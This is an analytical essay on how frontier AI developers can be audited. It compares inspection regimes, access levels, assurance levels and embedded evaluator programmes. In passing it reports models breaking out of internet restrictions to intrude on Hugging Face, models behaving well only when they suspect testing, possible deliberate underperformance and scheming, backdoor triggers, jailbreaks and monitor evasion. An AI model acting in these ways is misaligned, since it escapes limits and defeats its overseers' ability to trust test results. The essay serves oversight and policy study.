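An audit involves four tasks: setting the criteria, gathering evidence, judging the evidence and acting on the result. Larkfield, for example, claims that its model refuses at least 99 per cent of requests for help with chemical weapons. Setting the criteria for that claim means deciding which requests count and whether 99 per cent is enough. Gathering evidence means sending the requests, and judging it means deciding whether the results amount to a pass. If the model fails, acting on the result means making Larkfield repair the filter or withdraw the model.

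Under direct inspection, public officials do all of this. Among the bodies that check frontier developers, the EU's AI Office comes closest to direct inspection, although it can also appoint outside experts to gather evidence. The United States has partial versions, in which officials set the criteria and judge the results but companies choose whether to take part. One is the June order's classified testing of hacking ability, in which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered", as the law firm Skadden explains in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Another is the set of testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described as a sharp change from the White House's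 earlier approach.

Under licensing, the government decides who may audit and what the audits are for, and private firms do the examining. When audits are voluntary, Larkfield picks an auditor, negotiates what the auditor will examine, and decides what to do about the findings.

| Task | Direct inspection | Licensed auditors | Voluntary audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Government | Government sets the aims; auditors often propose the tests | Company, perhaps with its auditor |
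| Gathering evidence | Government | Auditor | Auditor, within the scope the company agrees |
| Judging evidence | Government | Auditor; the designation body may review its work | Auditor |
| Enforcing | Government | Government, if the law gives it the power | The company's own managers and board |

The same firm could run the same tests on Larkfield's filter as a licensed auditor or as a voluntary one, but Larkfield would have different options if it disliked the result. In a voluntary arrangement, it can hire another firm next year or stop having audits. Under licensing, it may still be able to switch firms, but the new firm will answer to the same designation body, and Larkfield can't stop having audits if the law requires them.

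### What nine other industries do

Other industries have faced this choice for decades. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes. Eight are American and cover the certification of airliners, radio devices and medical software; the accounts of listed companies and the risks of financial securities; and cybersecurity in nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth covers the EU's rules for large online platforms. For each regime, the paper records who writes the audit rules, who collects the evidence, who judges it, and who checks the auditors.

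They then scored each industry as low, medium or high on several features, using rough public measures. They measured uncertainty about risks by the length of the relevant international standards and the share still being drafted. They measured market concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of companies' market shares, which is higher when a few large firms dominate. Nuclear power scored 1,500. AI scored 1,875, assuming two developers each have a quarter of the market and four others each have an eighth.

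Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were poorly understood, where checking a company's claims was expensive, and where the evidence was sensitive. Stein and colleagues call this combination criticality. Concentrated markets also had more public auditing, presumably because officials can keep up with a few companies. Aviation and nuclear cybersecurity were highly critical, and officials were heavily involved throughout. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors. There are far too many devices for officials to test, the tests are standard, and a faulty device does relatively little harm.

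By this reasoning, governments should keep the AI tests that need access to a model's internals or that might reveal how to misuse it. Private firms can check a developer's governance and most of its security, and run standard question sets through the public interface. At Larkfield, government testers would use access to the model's internals to try to break the weapons filter, while a private auditor would check whether the safety team can actually stop a release.

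The division of tasks between governments and private auditors can change over time. In aviation, medical devices and several cybersecurity regimes, regulators learned from years of access to companies, wrote more standard guidelines, and could then leave more to private auditors. A government that never does testing would find it harder to write such guidelines. This seems to me the best reason for a government to start with more public involvement than it expects to need later. The counterargument is that public bodies hire and buy equipment slowly, and developers will not wait for them.

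The paper's staffing estimate is much weaker than its account of who does what. Stein and colleagues counted the audit staff at each American regulator and scaled the number to the size of the AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024.

| Regime | Auditing staff at the public body | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
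| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Company accounts, securities, radio devices | About 30 or fewer in each | Fewer than 30 |

They conclude that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of auditing staff if AI remains as critical and as concentrated as it looked when they wrote. Investigating a single threat could take up to a dozen people. But the estimates based on the three regimes with the most public involvement range from 100 to 2,000, and the nuclear estimate comes from multiplying 40 real employees by between 30 and 50. The method also doubles the estimate whenever the industry's revenue doubles, even if the number of developers stays the same. They call these figures rough approximations. I conclude from them only that a government doing its own critical tests needs far more than 36 people.

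The study also has a more basic limit, which it acknowledges: it describes who audits what but doesn't measure whether the audits work. It assumes that a regime suited to its industry's features will tend to be effective. With only nine cases, each with its own political history, the study can't show that officials' heavy involvement in aviation is the right balance, and aviation provides the best-known recent example of getting that balance wrong.

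### The Boeing 737 MAX

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work to employees of the manufacturer. These employees stay on the company's payroll but act for the FAA when they check whether a design meets the agency's rules. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

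A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reported in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that FAA engineers did not fully understand the software until after the first crash. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, then greatly increased how far it could move the plane's tail surface, without making sure the FAA's engineers understood the change.

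The House transportation committee's final report, published by its Democratic majority in 2020, describes how Boeing's incentives affected the people checking its work. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function would bring more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed that staff could keep describing it to outsiders as part of the older system. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

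The FAA had reasons to delegate some of the work. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that doing it all in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation in 2020, and flying had become much safer during the decades in which the FAA relied on it. Fewer than 50 FAA staff were overseeing about 1,500 authorised employees at Boeing, far fewer than the agency would have needed to do everything itself.

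The defence is right about staffing, but the FAA made its worst mistake before any delegated check. It meant to have its own engineers handle the new and dangerous parts of the design, but relied largely on Boeing to identify them. Congress addressed roughly this problem in a December 2020 law that kept delegation but required the FAA to review critical design features before delegating work on them. The law also required the FAA to approve the individual employees who would act on its behalf.

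A licensed AI auditor would face less undue pressure from Larkfield than a Boeing engineer faced from Boeing, because it would not be on Larkfield's staff. But an institute would still have to choose what to delegate. Suppose Larkfield gives its model the ability to run laboratory software and describes this in a routine notice as an improvement to existing tools. An institute that reads only the notice would leave the change to a private auditor, who would run last year's tests.

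### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious form of delegation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, a government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the industry must buy the services of one of these regulators, but can choose which one and can switch. The private regulators write their own detailed rules, develop their own technology for checking compliance, and compete for customers. The government monitors whether each regulator's customers achieve the required outcome, and withdraws the regulator's licence if they don't.

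The argument for private regulators starts from the plausible claim that legislators can say how much risk the public should bear but know little about how to test a model. AI companies know a lot about testing but shouldn't decide how much risk others bear. A private regulator can pay for scarce skills and change its methods without waiting for a new statute. Because the government sets the required outcome, private regulators are supposed to compete by finding cheaper and better ways of reaching it, not by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark accept that the companies might capture their private regulators, and they rely on government oversight to prevent it.

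So the scheme works only if the government can tell a good private regulator from a bad one. For self-driving cars it could, because if one regulator's cars crashed ten times as often per mile as another's, police reports would show it within months. Catastrophes are harder to judge by because they are rare. Suppose two regulators each supervise three developers for five years. Each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year is 1 in 1,000 under the good regulator and ten times that, 1 in 100, under the bad one. The bad regulator would have an 86 per cent chance of going five years without a catastrophe, compared with 98.5 per cent for the good one. An official who began with no idea which was which, and then saw one go five years without a catastrophe, should be only about 53 per cent confident that it was the good one.

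If the government judges licensed private regulators by outcomes, it will learn almost nothing until it's too late, and in the meantime the regulators can compete by being lenient. It has to judge them by something it can observe sooner, such as how many flaws they find. To do that, it needs to know which flaws matter, how a competent tester would look for them, and roughly how many a model is likely to have. It could, for example, give each regulator a model in which government staff had hidden 20 faults, and compare how many each one finds. But only people who can test models well could build such an exercise, and it would reveal little about whether regulators can find kinds of fault that nobody in government had thought of.

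A cheaper method is to have auditors check one another. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending disputed findings to auditors that had no part in the original assessment. The proposal borrows from a power of Britain's financial regulator, which can order an outside expert to review a firm at the firm's expense. The designation body would also see every report, including the confidential parts, and could compare auditors over time. These checks would expose a careless auditor if the others were careful, but not a weakness they all shared. The second review also depends on somebody raising a dispute, which a developer with an undeservedly good report has no reason to do.

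I conclude that a government that licenses private auditors needs far fewer testers than one that runs its own inspectorate, but those testers need almost as much expertise, because they have to be able to recognise a bad audit.

### The American measures of 2026

American legislators adopted or proposed several versions of these arrangements in 2026. California passed two laws in September. Senate Bill 813 lets organisations apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as an IVO by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to use one. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the agency will convene working groups to write the standards. The companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, with registration due by 2029, and bars anyone unregistered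 from offering or conducting an AI audit. If "audit" is read broadly, the ban could apply to researchers who test models without an invitation.

California will have designated auditors, but nobody has to hire them. Illinois did the reverse. Its Senate Bill 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, covering how they handle catastrophic risk, but names no authority to designate the auditors. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, and the effect of that rule depends heavily on whether an ordinary audit fee counts against independence. A developer could perhaps hire a Californian IVO for its Illinois audit, which would fill part of the gap in both systems.

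Connecticut's pilot is voluntary. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against standards the state sets, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This gives companies a reason to take part, but a company that wants to strengthen its legal defence will prefer the auditor most likely to pass it.

Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. A bill in Ohio would let the attorney general license IVOs and revoke the licence of any whose methods became obsolete. That is a sensible rule, but the attorney general's office would have to know the current state of AI testing to apply it.

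Two federal proposals would make audits compulsory nationwide. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department would assess very large developers every six months. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would also require two audits a year, but it gives the licensing power to the director of CAISSI. Applicants for a license would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and a procedure for prescribing fixes and checking that the developer had made them. The aim is for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both.

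This makes the draft quite close to a regulatory market, and it has the same problem. Nobody has an accepted way to estimate the probability that a model will help cause a catastrophe, let alone weigh it against the model's benefits. A director who licensed an auditor's plan would be endorsing the auditor's answer to a question the government can't answer itself. And if the White House can dismiss the director at will, as it reportedly removed Collin Burns, it can pressure the auditors whose licences the director controls.

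The draft also partly repeats the FAA's mistake. Developers would have to publish a new risk report when they make a "substantial modification" to a model, but each developer would describe in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. The Commerce Department could help by writing criteria for this decision, but its power to do so would expire after three years, as would the transparency rules unless Congress renewed them.

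According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Without such protection, few firms might be willing to audit for disasters that could cost billions of dollars. But losing its licence would then be almost the only penalty a careless auditor faced, so it becomes even more important that the government can detect careless work.

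The White House accord of 29 September, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, relies on voluntary audits. As Mascellino describes it, each company should control the risks of its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors make sure problems get fixed. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding.

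In early December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place. Each company must therefore choose its auditor at least a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor will presumably apply. A company might ask its new auditor to help write those standards, which would create the conflict of interest that Desai warns about, in which a firm reviews controls it helped to design.

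The table compares the measures. A dash means that Kalkar and colleagues list no such provision in their own comparison.

| Measure | Who must have an audit | How often | Who designates auditors | How it treats independence | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted) | Nobody | — | Government Operations Agency | Applicants must demonstrate it; working groups will write standards | — |
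| California AB 1405 (enacted) | Nobody | — | The same agency keeps the register | — | — |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Large frontier developers | Yearly from 2028 | Nobody specified | Auditors must be "financially independent" of frontier companies | The law sets rules for publishing results |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted) | Nobody; voluntary pilot | — | Department of Consumer Protection | — | The company gets no supporting evidence for lawsuits |
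| FRONTIER AI Act (introduced) | Very large frontier developers | Every six months | Commerce Department | — | — |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Frontier developers | Every six months | Director of CAISSI | Rules on conflicts and funding; applicants must show independence from the AI industry | The IVO prescribes repairs and checks them |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six signatories, by their own promise | No interval | Each company | Requires an "independent" auditor without defining the word | The company repairs the problem; a board committee oversees |

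The table's last column is the weakest because the enacted laws give more detail about who may audit than about what should follow a failed audit. A failed audit in Illinois may embarrass a developer, and the published result may help a prosecutor or a customer, but Kalkar and colleagues list no provision that would stop the developer from releasing the model.

### Catastrophic risk and ordinary harm

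Illinois's law and both federal proposals concern catastrophic risks from frontier models. The discussion draft sets thresholds for deaths and damage like those in California's Senate Bill 53, and counts only harm through weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed without human oversight, or loss of control. A hiring tool that wrongly rejected 100,000 applicants would not count. Kalkar and colleagues object that this focus lets developers shape their overseers' agenda. They point to a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk.

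Kalkar and colleagues base their argument partly on who needs the evidence. In a survey they cite, 91 per cent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. A hospital or an employer needs to know how a system behaves with its own staff and records, and it can't learn that from a test of the underlying model. The same model may draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent check. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want each finding to apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use. Some of them work for firms that evaluate AI and might gain from a larger market, but their point about hospitals is still true.

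The reply is that a licensing system has to start somewhere, and that catastrophic risk is the best place to start. People who never chose to use a model could die because of it, and no lawsuit could compensate them. There are only a few frontier developers, so a small designation body could keep track of them, whereas hundreds of thousands of organisations use AI. Bodies such as employment regulators, medical regulators and courts already oversee ordinary harms. Desai adds that assessments too expensive for smaller companies would leave gaps across the market. Kalkar and colleagues accept that many systems need no IVO, because internal testing or existing rules are enough.

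This reply justifies giving catastrophic risk priority, but not leaving out ordinary harms, where licensing has the best chance of working. Wrongful rejections and mistaken diagnoses happen often enough that a government could compare auditors' records within a year or two and withdraw the licences of the worst. For catastrophic risks, it would mostly have to trust its own judgement of the auditors' methods. Legislators have therefore chosen to apply licensing first to the risks where auditors' performance is hardest to judge. They may learn more about running a designation body from Connecticut's pilot, which covers AI systems and not just frontier models, than they would from the larger federal schemes.

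Existing regulators often can't get information from the company that built the system. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its own algorithm. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide complete and credible records on time, which hampered later audits. Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring developers to give the necessary information to auditors of systems that other organisations build on the developers' models. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to provide information to the businesses that build on them. A similar duty towards auditors would help an employment regulator examine a hiring tool, even if the legislature never licensed any IVOs.

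## How much do overseers need to see?

An auditor with a legal right to information still has to know what to ask for, and that depends on the claim being checked. Anyone with an account can test how often Larkfield's model refuses to help with weapons, but an auditor checking whether the filter runs on every copy of the model needs the company's internal records.

### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies access by what it lets an auditor do. It also cites an opposing view from Google, which argued while lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

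With black-box access, the auditor sends queries and reads the answers. This is enough to measure how often Larkfield's model refuses a standard list of requests, to try tricks that have worked on other models, and to run a program that rewords a request until the model complies. It is a poor way to find rare faults, because an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Suppose someone has tampered with the training data so that the model stops refusing harmful requests after a particular string of five words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10²⁰ such strings, and an auditor who tried a million a second would need about three million years to try them all.

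The auditor also can't examine the parts of the system separately. When Larkfield's product refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from the filter in front of it. The difference matters because a thief who stole the weights would have the model without the filter. Asking the model to explain its refusal doesn't help much, since language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached an answer.

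Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word and then picking one, and a developer can let the auditor see these probabilities. Suppose the model has a 1 in 5,000 chance of beginning its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure". An auditor who sees only the replies would need about 5,000 attempts, on average, to see this once, while one who sees the probabilities can find that probability with one query, then reword the request step by step to raise it.

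A developer can also let the auditor fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning can show whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or has only learned not to display it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training of large language models. They count fine-tuning as a white-box technique, but a developer can offer it through an interface and keep the weights on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5.

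White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes an input. The auditor can then calculate gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would change the output, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. Many of the attacks found this way look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on open models, whose weights they had, and then trying them on the closed ones.

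Activations can also provide evidence that a fault is absent, whereas queries can only show that one is present. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for flattery, but one with access to activations can train a simple program to tell from the model's internal state whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no such program succeeds, the model is probably not adapting to the difference, though the auditor may have used the wrong program. Casper and colleagues accept that these techniques are imperfect.

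Even an auditor with the weights would not know whether Larkfield's filter runs on every server. To find out, the auditor would need what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which is information about how the developer built and uses the model, such as source code, training data, logs, incident records, the company's own test results, and interviews with staff. Training data can show where a fault came from. Researchers who examined some widely used datasets found hateful and sexual content, and material related to child abuse, that others had overlooked. The company's test results show which risks it has already looked for, so the auditor can look for others. Interviews may reveal that staff ignore a written policy.

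An auditor who read every document at Larkfield but never queried the model would have only the company's account of it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) therefore treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Querying works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the actual system behaves. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to query the model, so the two papers disagree less than they might seem to. Both leave open how much further access is needed to check a particular claim.

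Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the results. For example, a finding that a model gave no help with weapons is much weaker evidence after two weeks of queries than after a year with access to the weights and logs.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would show readers at a glance how much confidence an audit can support, given its length, its access and how much the auditor took on trust. At the two lower levels, auditors can catch mistakes and sloppiness but would probably miss deliberate deception. At AAL-3 they should catch most deception, and at AAL-4 nearly all of it.

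| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with its filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of logs; safety documents; past incidents; interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
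| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; records of computing use; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

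Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures very uncertain. Following one claim through all four levels makes them easier to understand. Suppose Larkfield says its new model will not help anyone build a biological weapon.

In an AAL-1 audit, a small team has three weeks to query the model. Its biologists ask for help with planning experiments and fixing failed ones, first with the filters on and then with them off, and they read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. If they find nothing alarming, they can report that in three weeks, through this interface, they found no evidence that the model gives useful help with a biological weapon. They have to take Larkfield's word that this is the version it will release. They may also miss an ability that appears only with very skilled prompting.

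An AAL-2 team would have several months. It would rerun a sample of Larkfield's own biology tests to see whether the company had reported only the favourable ones, look for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and check that customers were getting the model it had tested. It would also interview the people who approved the release. The team might conclude that the unfiltered model can help with some steps towards a weapon, that the filters stopped every attack the team tried, and that Larkfield followed its own rules before release. These findings would be less flattering to Larkfield than the AAL-1 result, but much more useful to a minister. Larkfield could still be running an unfiltered copy in a part of the company that the team did not sample.

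At AAL-3, the auditors stay for years and can look at anything. They account for Larkfield's computing power, so they would probably notice a large secret training run. They could conclude that no Larkfield model, released or internal, gives substantial help with a biological weapon while its safeguards are working, and they could withdraw that conclusion when something changed. Someone who suspected Larkfield of tampering with the monitoring equipment still wouldn't accept the auditors' conclusion.

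AAL-4 is meant to satisfy that person. Several teams with no ties to one another inspect Larkfield's data centres at short notice, hardware checks confirm what the chips have been running, and staff can earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing power. The conclusion is much the same as at AAL-3, but it should hold even if Larkfield has been trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

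Even an AAL-4 audit would not prove that the model will never help anyone build a biological weapon, because somebody may find a new way round the filters the next day. Moving up the scale also does much more to remove doubts about the company than doubts about the science. For example, inspecting the data centres won't improve the biologists' questions if those questions are a poor guide to what a weapon-maker needs.

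In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best existing practice. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

### What tests of the finished model miss

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release. By then the developer may have been using it internally for months to write code, run experiments and help build the next model.

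During internal testing at OpenAI in 2026, models bypassed restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo benefits from this argument because it wants to work inside developers, but the timing supports the argument, since testing a model after an accident cannot prevent that accident.

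Risk also depends on how a model is deployed. A customer's copy of Larkfield's model may only answer questions, while a copy that works as an agent inside the company may have passwords, access to the source code and permission to start other programs. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, therefore want outsiders to examine how developers monitor and restrict their internal agents, and how their models behave throughout training. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the error of examining a company's best-known product and applying the result to the whole company, which may also have research models, early versions for business partners and internal tools with much wider permissions.

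A model may also behave well only because it suspects it is being tested, in which case its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do in ordinary use. Models sometimes say they suspect a test, and Apollo Research lists this "evaluation awareness" among the three main limitations of testing only the final version.

This could greatly weaken a result. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 scenarios and the model never misbehaves. If all the scenarios are informative, the evaluator can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the model misbehaves in fewer than 0.3 per cent of such scenarios. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 40 are informative, and the upper limit rises to about 7 per cent.

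That calculation assumes the worst case. The model might behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, or it might suspect tests just as often in real use, in which case its good behaviour would carry over. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers has no good way to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose Larkfield's new model misbehaves less often than its predecessor in the same scenarios, but also mentions more often that it may be in a test. It may be better behaved or just better at spotting tests.

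Deeper access helps somewhat. An evaluator who can read the model's raw reasoning can set aside the scenarios in which the model wrote that it suspected a test, but would miss any suspicion it didn't write down. With access to activations, an evaluator can look for the internal pattern that accompanies suspicion, suppress it and run the test again. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour increased in some tests. An evaluator inside the company can also read records of the model's ordinary internal work, which nobody set up as a test.

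### The embedded programmes of autumn 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. METR made two short visits of this kind before the larger programmes began. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

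In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise for his company.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving outside evaluators access to its internal systems. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Six employees of the evaluator METR received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic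 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

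In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. It says they will receive some of the same internal resources as its own researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" for a team that will look for attempts by models to subvert the mechanisms that control them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce will review how well the company's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

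| Programme | People and time | Access | Main limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's own risk team | Depends on Anthropic's continued consent |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people, four months | For the first stage: selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, conversations with researchers | OpenAI selects the models; rules define the scope |
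| OpenAI and METR | Two assessments planned; the second agreed only in preliminary form | For the first: checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Nothing beyond that run in the first phase |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; raw reasoning; selected evaluations; many transcripts; safety documents | OpenAI decides on requests for more |
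| OpenAI and Goodfire | Interpretability researchers | Model internals | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily. But he argues that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. He finds it plausible that they fulfill OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, as the company claims, but OpenAI did not mention the stronger promise Altman had made two months earlier. He thinks Goodfire's part closely resembles contract work for OpenAI.

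One of OpenAI's own evaluators agrees with him that OpenAI has not granted employee-like access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI can reasonably answer that this is a first phase, and that an evaluator examining one training run doesn't need to see the whole company. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but have not finalised the details. So Altman has not yet kept his promise, and the terms of the 2027 assessment will be better evidence of whether he intends to.

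Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise, but it has critics too. Before the programme began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to the company, had too few staff, and would have no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but the law gives those supervisors access, while METR needs Anthropic's permission.

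Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check at all. METR's single visitor in March found vulnerabilities that might otherwise have stayed in place, and the public would still have known about METR's findings if Anthropic had ended the arrangement afterwards. But access that a company can withdraw is least reliable when the evaluator is about to find something very damaging. Outsiders would at least notice if Anthropic suddenly ended METR's access, and they could draw their own conclusions.

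### From access to evidence

In September, Brookings warned that access is not evidence and asked how to ensure that the promised programmes would produce useful results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why this question matters. The evaluators saw extensive internal data and could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about what it showed overall. More access would not have removed that uncertainty, since Anthropic's own staff shared it.

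The access was still valuable. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version would have had much less basis for challenging the company on this.

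Evaluators need time to turn access into findings. Casper and colleagues note that developers often spend weeks or months choosing the code and settings for fine-tuning a model. An outsider who received the weights without those settings could spend most of a short visit trying to get the training to work. In six weeks, Transluce may be able to judge whether OpenAI's tests are well designed, but it will have little chance to see whether the company corrects any weaknesses. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents. Companies can also prepare for a fixed visit, which unannounced visits would prevent.

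Evaluators have to be skilled enough to use what they see. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If a second team can't repeat a test and get a similar answer, readers have to rely on the first team's judgement, however much that team saw.

Unclear criteria are just as damaging. Suppose Larkfield opens all its records, and the auditor finds that Larkfield's monitors miss 3 per cent of dangerous actions by internal agents. If nobody set a limit beforehand, Larkfield can call this excellent, its critics can call it reckless, and the auditor has no agreed basis for deciding who is right.

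Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial solution, which is for evaluators to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may not amount to much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. It developed the approach for scheming, and Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

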